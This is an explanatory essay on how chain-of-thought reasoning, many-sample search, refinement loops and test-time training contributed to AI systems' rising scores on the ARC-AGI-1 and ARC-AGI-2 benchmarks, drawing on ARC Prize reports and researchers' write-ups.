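A long chain of reasoning is not enough by itself, because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches a mistake, a chain of 200 steps will be error-free only 13% of the time. A standard model will also write a long explanation on request, but the explanation helps much less if the model continues from a wrong guess as though it were right.

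ARC Prize's mid-2025 article *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* says that reasoning models add the ability to detect when their reasoning is going in circles and to choose whether to pursue an idea or try another, because they read their own output as they go. OpenAI similarly describes the "max" setting of GPT-5.6, a model from July 2026, as giving it more time to "explore alternatives, run checks, and revise its approach".

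A model can check a candidate rule unusually easily on ARC tasks, because the demonstrations include correct outputs. But it does the checking itself, in text, and can misread a grid. Checking also can't help a model that never thinks of the right rule. ARC Prize expected this to limit o1, arguing that refining a chain of reasoning corrects mistakes only up to a point.

### Whether a chain of thought is search

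Guessing a rule, testing it and trying another is search in a loose sense. Chollet suspected that o3 searched in a stricter sense, with a separate evaluator guiding the model through a tree of possible chains of reasoning. But when OpenAI announced o3, Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from more of the same training.

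ARC Prize changed its view of whether o1 uses search. In September 2024, it speculated that OpenAI applied search or backtracking to o1's reasoning as it answered, perhaps with one model proposing steps and another criticising them. Four months later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) listed o1 as running without search, and only the o3 preview as using search and sampling. ARC Prize inferred both descriptions from outside OpenAI, and by mid-2025 it acknowledged that nobody outside a company could be sure which methods that company's system used.

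The o3 preview averaged roughly 56,000 tokens per sample at both of the settings that ARC Prize tested, as one would expect if each sample were a single long chain. A tree search inside each sample could produce the same totals, so the figures are consistent with Chollet's guess but don't require it.

DeepSeek's R1 is better evidence because anyone can download it and run it as an ordinary language model that writes a single chain of reasoning. It scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, not far below o1's 20.5% at low effort, so a system doesn't need tree search to come close to o1 at that setting.

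DeepSeek had also tried tree search and given it up. In the first version of their paper, Guo and colleagues described splitting answers into steps and exploring them with Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a learned model that scored partial solutions. There are far more ways to continue a text than moves in a chess position, so they capped the number of branches, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a reliable scorer for unfinished reasoning. They thought tree search might still help at answer time with a good scorer.

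In a single chain, the same model proposes ideas, judges them and decides when to stop, so a good result is evidence about the model itself, whereas a good tree search result depends partly on the scorer. Within the chain, the model can also use what it learned from a failed attempt, because the attempt is still in its input.

### From GPT-4o to the released o3

ARC Prize tested o1-preview within a day of its release in September 2024. On the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4o scored 5%, the smaller o1-mini 9.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and o1-preview 18%. The reasoning model o1-preview thus scored more than three times as high as OpenAI's standard model, GPT-4o, but only about four percentage points higher than Anthropic's standard model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 400 public tasks, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were practically tied, at 21.2% and 21%.

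o1-preview scored slightly higher than Claude on ARC but took ten times as long, according to ARC Prize's summary. ARC Prize's table puts the ratio at fourteen, with averages of 4.2 and 0.3 minutes per task. o1-preview's results alone would be weak evidence that long chains of reasoning help on ARC.

The full version of o1 came out in December 2024 with a choice of reasoning effort, which allowed a better test. DeepSeek's models followed in January. ARC Prize compared them on the semi-private set:

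| System | Score | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 |

The three o1 rows are the most informative because OpenAI presents them as one model with different amounts of thinking. If that is right, the rise from 20.5% to 35% did not come from a larger network or newer training data. The gains shrink quickly, with the first 6,000 extra tokens adding 10.5 points and the next 9,000 adding 4.

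The other rows show that a model's score depends only partly on how much it writes. R1-Zero wrote nearly as much as o1 did at medium effort but solved less than half as many tasks. It only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did no extended reasoning. A long chain of reasoning can therefore raise a model's score without making it better than a different model that answers directly.

ARC Prize also found little of the muddled language in R1-Zero's answers that DeepSeek had reported. It concluded from this and from the similar scores of R1-Zero and R1 that models do not need human-labelled reasoning where answers are easy to check. It thought models still need such labels to reason across a wider range of subjects.

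The preview of o3, running many samples per task, had reached 76% and 88%. The version OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, compared with 21% and 42% for the smaller o4-mini. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

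OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It accepted images, was tuned for chat, and could not use as much test-time compute. OpenAI also said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC tasks. The drop from 76% therefore has several possible causes, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

o3 at medium effort scored nearly twice what ARC Prize called a ceiling of about 30% for systems that write one chain of reasoning. ARC Prize found this striking and speculated that OpenAI might be using better sampling or some other improvement. The ceiling looked less firm by mid-2025, when ARC Prize had measured 40% for Claude Sonnet 4 with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens and about 33% for two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

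A complete run of o3 at high effort then scored 60.8%, at $0.50 per task. OpenAI's o3-pro, a version of o3 that cost about eight times as much ($4.16 per task), scored 59.3%.

### Why o3's longer answers were more often wrong

In ARC Prize's April data, the answers that o3 returned first were more often correct, and wrong answers used more tokens than right ones. This pattern alone doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors.

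A simpler explanation is that harder tasks take more thinking. A model that finds a rule fitting all the demonstrations can stop and answer. If it doesn't find one, it keeps trying, so a long chain is often a sign that the task was difficult for that model. An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a model attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones at two levels of effort:

| Effort | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total solved |
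|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 45 solved, 5,000 tokens each | 10 solved, 30,000 tokens each | 55 |
| High | 46 solved, 10,000 tokens each | 15 solved, 60,000 tokens each | 61 |

At high effort, wrong answers average about 55,000 tokens and right ones about 22,000. Yet high effort solves more tasks of both kinds than lower effort does. To find out whether more thinking lowers accuracy, a tester has to compare different amounts of thinking on the same tasks.

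ARC Prize's data support this explanation. Many high-effort runs did not finish, and models also tended to miss those tasks at lower effort. When both medium and high effort solved a task, high effort cost more because it used more tokens to reach the same answer.

Scoring only the tasks a model finishes can also inflate its score. At high effort, o3 answered 37 of the 100 semi-private tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard and predicted that broader testing would lower it. The later score of 60.8% is consistent with that prediction.

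Extra thinking can still make a model fail an individual task. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a model from July 2026, failed at least three public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at maximum effort that it had solved at high effort, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. Models pick tokens partly at random, so some reversals like these would occur even between two runs at the same setting. The DeepSeek model's total score still rose with each increase in effort.

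### The closest matched pairs

Comparing effort levels shows what extra reasoning adds to a model that already reasons. Measuring what reasoning adds over a direct answer requires a standard model and a reasoning model that are otherwise alike. The table lists the closest pairs with scores on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, along with some comparisons of effort levels.

| Comparison | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning | How well matched |
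|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1-preview | 5% | 18% | Poorly: same company, but OpenAI has not said whether they share a base model |
| Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini (low) | 5.5% | 16.5% | Poorly: same company, but the reasoning model is smaller |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1-Zero | — | 14% | Closely: R1-Zero is V3's base model plus reinforcement learning |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking off and on | — | 35.7% | Very closely: one model, two settings |
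| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off and on | — | 40% | Very closely: one model, two settings |
| o1, low and high effort | 20.5% | 35% | Very closely, but both settings reason |
| o4-mini, low and medium effort | 21% | 42% | Very closely, but both settings reason |
| o3, low and high effort | 41% | 60.8% | Very closely, but both settings reason |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, low and maximum effort | 84% | 89% | Very closely, but both settings reason |

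xAI's two Grok models cost almost the same to run, at about one cent per task, because the smaller one costs less per word but writes more. The smaller model, which reasoned before answering, solved three times as many tasks as Grok 3, which answered directly, even though Grok 3's size should have given it an advantage. This suggests that reasoning helps, but it isn't conclusive, because price is only a rough guide to computation and the two models probably differ in training data as well.

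ARC Prize's analysis of DeepSeek's models has no ARC score for V3, so there is no baseline for measuring how much extended reasoning helped on ARC. It compares the models on AIME 2024 instead, reporting about 40% for V3, 71% for R1-Zero and 76% for R1. The V3 figure is probably for the finished chat model, since Guo and colleagues reported that R1-Zero started from 15.6%. Models can also rely on recall much more on AIME problems than on ARC tasks.

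The cleanest comparison would pair runs of the same Claude model with thinking on and off. ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison includes the Claude models only with thinking on, but a copy of its March 2026 leaderboard in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* lists both kinds of run for Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Even these pairs could overstate the gain from reasoning if the models answer unusually badly without it.

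The standard models in ARC Prize's mid-2025 table all scored 5.5% or less, while every reasoning model scored at least 15.8%. The gap appeared across several companies' models, so it is hard to attribute to one company's data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14% shows that a standard model could come close to the lowest reasoning-model score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a 2026 model at different levels of reasoning effort, including "none". ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of test, made up of games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. In the basic set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% at "none", 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. It is hard to explain why a small amount of reasoning would do so much worse than none.

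One possible reason is that "none" did not remove all reasoning. The model chose notes to carry from one move to the next, and it could have reasoned in them. Willison also reported that Astra does not support the "none" setting. In a second set-up, where the software kept the model's private reasoning between moves, the scores were 96.7% at "none" and 98.6% at maximum. These results are weak evidence of how Astra would do if it had to answer a grid task directly.

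### ARC-AGI-2 from under 10% to over 90%

In mid-2025 the gains on ARC-AGI-1 had barely carried over to the harder ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort and 2.9% at medium, according to ARC Prize. In ARC Prize's comparison a few weeks later, Claude Opus 4 scored highest at 8.6%, followed by o3 at high effort with 6.5%. R1 scored 1.3%, and the standard models Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick solved no tasks.

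ARC Prize concluded from these uniformly poor results that all the leading reasoning systems shared the same limitations, and that the field still needed new ideas. The results did show that a long chain was not enough for tasks in which several rules interact. They were weaker evidence about what the approach could eventually do, and the scores rose very quickly over the next year:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
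|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4, 16,000 thinking tokens | 8.6% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 64,000 thinking tokens | 37.6% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Opus 4.5's score was the highest ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model when it published its review of the 2025 competition in early December. Scores from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per release and does not list effort settings.

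By the autumn of 2026, the result no longer depended on one company's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% in October, and in November its Gemini 4 Carbon reached 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 93.8%. These models and GPT-6.2 all scored 98.5% on the older test, ARC-AGI-1. The identical scores suggest that the models have reached the practical limit of that test, which can no longer separate them.

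Not all models score highly, however. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, also released in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74% and 23.5%. Beam did better than the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the older test, but still failed about three quarters of ARC-AGI-2.

### What changed besides thinking time

Part of the rise came from longer reasoning. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the thinking budget in the tests quadrupled. Comparing effort levels within a single model gives some idea of how much longer reasoning can contribute. On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 46% at low effort, 56% at high and 61.4% at maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 rose only from 88.3% at high effort to 90.4% at maximum on the same test, and stayed at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

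Going from low to maximum effort removed a similar share of the DeepSeek model's errors on both tests, 31% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29% on ARC-AGI-2. The gain in points was larger on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test (15.4 compared with 5), because the model had many more errors left to correct there. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the score curves for reasoning systems typically flatten as thinking time increases.

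Most of the improvement must have come from changes to the models. At its lowest setting, V4 Flash 0731 scored more than five times as much on ARC-AGI-2 as any system in the mid-2025 comparison did at any setting. Even at maximum effort, it cost $0.04 per task, compared with $1.93 for Claude Opus 4. Effort settings are not equivalent across models, and "low" in 2026 may allow a longer chain than "high" did in 2025. Still, no setting available on the older models would have brought their scores close to 46%.

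Results from later versions of the same model line support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's May 2025 revision of R1 raised its ARC-AGI-1 score from 15.8% to 21.2%, while its cost per task fell slightly. DeepSeek's Flash models scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of July 2026, 72.9% in September and 78.1% in October. Eleven weeks of development added 16.7 points, slightly more than going from low to maximum effort had.

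Outsiders cannot tell exactly what those weeks of development changed. Better training may have taught the models to propose more promising rules, notice failures sooner and keep track of more interacting parts. In that case, much of the gain still comes from long reasoning, because each token is more useful. Stronger base models could also have made better first guesses, so less searching was needed.

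Practice on similar puzzles is another possible cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* discusses this possibility for Opus 5's sudden gain on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic has not explained the gain. Annotators could have labelled good reasoning, failed attempts and recoveries on puzzles of the same type, and reinforcement learning could then have rewarded the model for exploring and discovering rules. A company could do this without seeing a secret task.

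This explanation fits ARC-AGI-2 at least as well, because its grid format has been public since 2019. Developers also had a reason to work on it. Chollet and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025. Practice on similar puzzles could teach a model which rules are likely and how to test them, though it would not give the model the rule of an unseen task.

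Running the leading models of 2026 on ARC-AGI-2 with reasoning off would help to separate these causes. A high score would mean that the networks had learned to recognise such rules almost at sight, through better general training or through practice. If the score fell back towards the single digits of mid-2025, that would mean the models' performance depends mostly on the chain of reasoning. ARC Prize's pages for V4 Flash 0731 and Opus 5 don't include such a run. The lowest setting listed is "low" for V4 Flash 0731 and "high" for Opus 5.

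## Drawing many answers and refining them with feedback

A model that writes one chain of thought makes one attempt at a problem, however long the chain is. Search in the strict sense uses test-time compute to generate many attempts, and a procedure outside the model chooses among them or sends the better ones back for revision. It works on both standard and reasoning models, and a tester can add or remove it without retraining the model, so its effect is easier to isolate than that of trained reasoning.

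### Why many attempts need a verifier

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

which is the quantity that pass@k estimates. If p is 5%, ten attempts include a correct answer 40% of the time, and a hundred attempts do so 99.4% of the time. If p is zero, no number of attempts helps.

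If about five of a hundred answers are correct, majority voting may not find them. Voting makes a model more reliable only when the right answer is already among its most common ones. Suppose the model gives the right grid in 5% of attempts, one wrong grid in 40% and another in 20%, and scatters the rest over many different grids. A vote among a hundred answers will almost always rank the two wrong grids first and second, so they take both of the attempts ARC allows. The vote is then almost never right, even though a single answer would be right one time in twenty.

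A verifier that recognises correct answers would find the five. In ARC tasks, the demonstrations can serve as a partial verifier. If the model writes a program instead of a grid, software can run the program on each demonstration input and discard it if any result differs from the known output. This check takes very little compute and involves no judgement by a model.

But a program that passes every demonstration can still be wrong. Different programs can reproduce all the demonstrations and still produce different outputs for the test grid, as with the two rules that fitted the invented task.

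### Two thousand programs for each task

Ryan Greenblatt tried this approach on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, before any reasoning model was available. According to ARC Prize, he had GPT-4o, a standard model, write 2,048 Python programs for each task and checked them against the demonstrations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that he also had the model debug the most promising failed programs. The system scored 43% on the semi-private tasks and 42% on the public ones. When ARC Prize asked GPT-4o for the output grid directly, it had scored 5% on the semi-private tasks and 9% on the public ones.

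Newer training data and reinforcement learning cannot explain this rise, because the model stayed the same. The number of attempts does not explain all of it either, because Greenblatt also asked the model for programs instead of grids. Chollet and colleagues note that the approach also needs a lot of work on the prompt.

Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time he doubled the number of programs. The formula above suggests why. With k attempts, a search mostly solves tasks on which the model succeeds more often than about once in k. If the test contains as many tasks with success rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 as between 1 in 200 and 1 in 400, and the same holds for each further halving, then each doubling of attempts makes the same number of new tasks solvable. Such a curve gives some information about the mix of tasks but very little about how intelligent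 the search is. ARC Prize similarly observed that any brute-force search produces such curves.

Chollet and colleagues estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. Reaching that score would take between 15 and 16 more doublings of the number of programs, each adding about 2.7 points.

Search without any language model did nearly as well. The 2020 entries, mostly brute-force searches, together solved 49% of the private tasks, and ARC Prize estimates that brute force can solve half or more of them. The best single brute-force entry scored 40%. Chollet and colleagues concluded at the end of 2024 that search guided by a language model did not decisively beat brute force at comparable budgets. The scores are only roughly comparable, because Greenblatt's comes from the semi-private tasks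 and the brute-force scores come from the private ones.

These brute-force programs relied on libraries of grid operations that people had designed for ARC, whereas GPT-4o wrote ordinary Python. Even so, a score in the forties on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence that a system reasons, because a fast computer with a good library of operations can reach that score by trying combinations.

### The o3 preview

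In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 at two settings chosen by OpenAI, one with 6 samples per task and one with 1,024.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 6 | 278,000 | 82.8% |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 24 million | 91.5% |

On the semi-private tasks, the larger setting used about 172 times as much compute, or 7.4 doublings, and scored 11.8 points higher. That is only about 1.6 points per doubling, but the extra compute removed nearly half of the failures that remained with 6 samples. The compute ratio is a better guide than the price, which ARC Prize has revised more than once.

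ARC Prize's report does not explain how OpenAI reduced 1,024 samples to a final answer. Chollet guessed that an evaluator model was involved. He pointed out that a chain of thought is a set of instructions in ordinary language, so software cannot run it on the demonstrations as it can run a Python program. Another model has to judge it, and that model may judge badly on unfamiliar tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, about 9% of the public tasks remained unsolved, although ARC Prize considers them straightforward for people.

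Most of the preview's lead over earlier systems did not come from the number of samples. If the slope of 1.6 points per doubling held from six samples down to one, using a single sample would lower the score by only about four points. This is a rough guess, because the slope may well be steeper with fewer samples. Greenblatt's experiment also supports this conclusion. Even if GPT-4o's programs averaged only 200 tokens, 2,048 of them would contain more text than the o3 preview wrote per task with six samples, yet GPT-4o solved far fewer tasks.

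The o3 preview may have been a better model for these tasks partly because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training set. The model could not have learned the answers to the hidden tasks this way, because those tasks have their own rules. But it could have learned the format, the kinds of object and operation that the designers favour, and how to test a rule against demonstrations. Its score therefore does not show how well it would have done without prior training on ARC tasks.

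The ARC training alone does not explain the gain from 75.7% to 87.5%, because both settings used the same trained model. It could explain an unknown part of the 75.7%. Measuring that part would require a run of the same preview without the ARC training, which ARC Prize did not have.

OpenAI said it had not trained the version of o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC. That version's best semi-private score was 60.8%, about 15 points below the preview with 6 samples. The ARC training could account for all of that gap or none of it, because the released model also differed from the preview in design, tuning and available compute. ARC Prize also thought the released model had probably had some indirect exposure to ARC tasks, since they are on the public internet.

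Chollet called the preview's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. In the same announcement, he noted that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could by then solve 81% of the private tasks. Those entries were built only for ARC, so high scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not require a general reasoning model. The preview's result was more surprising because the model was meant for general use, although its training on ARC blurs that distinction.

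### Refining candidates with feedback

A program that gets all but two cells of the demonstrations right is probably close to the solution, but sampling a new program independently makes no use of it. A refinement loop gives the model its earlier attempt and the result of the check, then prompts it for a better one. Chollet and colleagues call the emergence of these loops the central theme of progress on ARC in 2025.

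Jeremy Berman built two of the best-known examples. The later one, which he describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, evolves instructions written in English. It uses xAI's reasoning model Grok 4 and works on each task as follows:

1. Grok 4 writes 30 candidate instructions for turning an input grid into its output.
2. For each candidate, a separate run of the model follows the instruction on every demonstration input, as if the output were unknown. Software compares the resulting grids with the true outputs and scores the candidate by the demonstrations it solves, with partial credit for correct cells.
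3. If no candidate solves every demonstration, the model revises each of the five best. It sees the instruction, the grids that the instruction produced, the true outputs and a marked-up view of the differences.
4. If there is still no perfect candidate, the model receives the five best together and writes five new instructions that combine their strengths.

The loop therefore tries at most 40 instructions. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 29.4%, compared with 25% for the previous best result and 16% for the best models on their own.

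Berman's first version evolved Python functions, but he found that the rules in ARC-AGI-2 were often too complicated to express neatly in code. The rules were easier to state in English, but checking them became less reliable. Unlike Python code, which runs the same way every time, a model can make mistakes when following instructions, so a correct instruction may fail a demonstration.

The Python version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, and generated up to 500 functions per task. It raised Claude's score on the semi-private tasks from 14% to 53.6%, as ARC Prize reported in *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). This gain combines the effects of many attempts and feedback, which Berman separated in one experiment. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he compares two ways of using 200 calls to Claude on each of 60 training tasks. Writing 200 independent functions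 solved 42 tasks, while writing 50 and then refining them over three further generations solved 45.

Nineteen of those 45 solutions came from the later generations, but that count exaggerates the importance of feedback, because the other arm's extra independent attempts would also have solved most of those 19 tasks. The net gain from feedback was three tasks out of 60, which is small enough to be chance. Berman saw the benefit mainly on tasks where the independent attempts had come within a cell or two of the answer.

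Refinement can also get stuck. Berman describes a task with three demonstrations, where 30 functions solve the first two and one function solves only the third. If the loop keeps the ten highest scorers, it discards the only function that contains the idea needed for the third. He therefore added prompts that pool several parent functions, including at least one that solved each demonstration, even if no single parent solved them all. Feedback also doesn't help a model that cannot use it. Berman describes reasoning models that kept calling a plainly asymmetrical object symmetrical, even after correction.

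Poetiq, an AI company, built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that also expresses candidate rules as code. ARC Prize verified that the loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. Deep Think, Google's own mode for spending more compute on Gemini 3, had scored lower, at 45%, and cost more than twice as much, at $77.16 per task, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

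The Poetiq result shows that a loop greatly improves a reasoning model's performance on tasks whose answers the model cannot have stored. ARC Prize reports no run that spent $31 per task on independent Gemini attempts, so it is unclear how much of the 23-point gain came from refinement. The loop may also be of little use outside ARC. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* mentions an observer's objection that Poetiq's method is specific to ARC. Chollet and colleagues agree that the loops they have seen are domain-specific, though they expect more general versions wherever a verifier exists.

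### Many kinds of candidate and a judge that reads them all

The independent researcher Johan Land took nearly the opposite approach to Berman's. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) argues that on tasks that leading models fail, the right answer is usually a minority answer. He therefore tried to make the candidate answers as different from each other as possible and to choose among them without counting votes.

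His system generates up to 29 candidates per test grid with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the task, some from a picture of it, and some from programs that the models write. If the early candidates agree, the system stops. Otherwise, three separate runs of GPT-5.2 each judge all the candidates, with their full reasoning, and pick the best two. The two grids with the most points become the final answers.

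Land's system scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, so Land gained 20 points for about twenty times the price. He had tuned the system on the public tasks, where it scored 76.1%. The small gap between its public and semi-private scores suggests that the tuning did not fit the system closely to the public tasks.

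Land published complete records of his run on the public tasks, so readers can see where it lost answers. The 120 tasks contain 167 test grids.

| Way of choosing | Test grids solved, of 167 |
|---|---|
| The two most common candidates | 120 |
| The judges, choosing among the candidates | 127 |
| The judges, also allowed to write a new answer | 128 |
| A perfect judge of the same candidates | 144 |

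Counting votes would have been enough for most of the solved grids. The judges added seven that voting would have missed, all with the right answer in the minority. On one of these, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid, 8 gave another wrong grid and only one was right. Nearly all the candidates used the same basic rule and differed only over what happens at the border, so the judges used the two attempts to cover both possibilities.

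For 17 grids, the judges failed to choose a correct candidate when one existed. In one of these, the demonstrations show water flowing downwards, and the test adds walls that block it. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges chose the majority answer, which ignored them. The demonstrations contain no walls, so they could not show which answer was right, and the judges had no better evidence than the models that produced the candidates.

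Using different representations also mattered. Land looked at the 130 grids for which the system had generated all 29 candidates. For six of them, the only correct candidates were based on pictures, for seven on programs and for two on text. On one task that requires tracing the edge of a shape, every text and picture candidate failed, but several programs succeeded. Drawing 29 samples of a single kind would probably have produced a correct candidate for fewer tasks, though Land did not run that comparison.

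Land reports that iterative refinement made his system worse. When he had one prompt produce hints for the next, or split the work into finding objects and then finding the rule, the candidates became more alike and the system solved fewer hard tasks. Land and Berman tested different kinds of refinement, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The stages Land discarded passed a model's own interpretation of the task from one prompt to the next, while Berman's loop passed on the measured difference between a predicted grid and the true one. Land kept that kind of feedback elsewhere in his system, where models wrote many of the candidate programs by running their code, inspecting the output and correcting the code. Both findings are informal. Land did not compare refinement with independent attempts at equal cost, and each of his headline scores comes from a single run.

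### Training on the task itself

A system can also use the demonstrations to change the network's weights. In test-time training, it briefly trains a pretrained model, usually a fairly small one, on the task's demonstrations. Three demonstrations are too few for this, so the system first makes altered copies of them. In the invented task, it might recolour the grids so that a 5 or an 8 fills the row, and the model would learn that the colour makes no difference. The adapted model then predicts the test output directly. For the next task, the system adapts a new copy of the pretrained model.

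As in Berman's loop, the demonstrations provide the feedback that drives each improvement. But test-time training improves the network itself, and nobody can read the rule it has learned. Chollet and colleagues place program search and test-time training at opposite ends of a spectrum. In their account, program search builds deep combinations of a few generic operations, while test-time training makes shallow combinations of the many specialised functions already stored in a pretrained model. Test-time training therefore relies more on what the model has stored, even when the task is new.

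Test-time training was the strongest method in the 2024 competition, where entries ran offline on modest hardware. The two best entries used it to score 55.5% and 53.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. According to Chollet and colleagues, no entry that predicted grids directly with a fixed network had passed 11%, though their count evidently leaves out commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A team at MIT reported that test-time training made an 8-billion-parameter model about six times as accurate as the same kind of model with ordinary fine-tuning, reaching 53% on the public tasks.

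The MIT team (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, 2024) then combined its method with a Cornell team's models in a joint entry, which was also trained on 400,000 artificial ARC-like tasks. It scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than 10 points between those sets as a sign of overfitting, and this gap was about 15. Berman's Python system, by comparison, scored 58.5% and 53.6%.

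The ARChitects, one of the leading teams in 2024, chose among answers without running a program. They favoured answers that stayed the same when the team altered the task in ways that should not matter. This check is weaker than testing whether a program reproduces a demonstration, but it can be applied to the test grid, whose correct output is unknown.

NVARC, which won the 2025 competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2, also used test-time training. It relied heavily on artificial training tasks and scored 24% on the private tasks at about $0.20 per task.

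Two much smaller networks show how far optimisation on individual tasks can go without a language model. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and no pretraining on text. It keeps a current answer and a separate block of numbers as working memory. At each step, it updates the memory several times from the task, the current answer and the memory's previous contents, then uses it to revise the answer. It repeats this up to 16 times. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 at high effort scored 60.8% and 6.5% respectively.

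CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Training minimises the length of the puzzle's description, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. For example, "Each coloured cell fills its row" is shorter than a list of every cell in every output. CompressARC solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

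This is the clearest case in which recall cannot explain the result, because the network has never seen any other puzzle or any text. Its design does include some built-in knowledge, which makes it treat certain altered versions of a grid in corresponding ways. Still, GPT-4o, which had trained on much of the internet, solved only 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks when answering directly. On these puzzles, some adaptation to the task at hand helped more than training on a vast amount of text without such adaptation.

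### How much each part contributes

The best way to separate the loop's effect from the model's is to run the same loop on several models. Imbue, an AI company, did this in *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026). It evolved Python programs for up to 16 rounds per task, with the same prompts and settings for each model.

| Model | Alone | With the loop | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
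| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% |

Imbue measured these scores itself on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so they may be inflated, but the differences between them are more informative. With the loop, Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights, scored exactly as high as Gemini 3 Flash did alone. Flash with the loop still scored far below Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. On this evidence, switching to a much better model improves scores more than adding a good loop. The loop also removed a larger share of the failures for stronger models, presumably because they propose better candidates and make better use of the corrections.

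Search accounts for the gains within a single model: GPT-4o's rise from 5% to 43%, the 11.8 points the o3 preview gained from more samples, and at least part of Poetiq's 23-point gain. These gains are good evidence that extra computation helps on tasks whose answers the model has not stored, since the model's memory was the same before and after. But search can only find answers the model produces at least occasionally. In Land's run, 22 of the 39 unsolved grids had no correct candidate.

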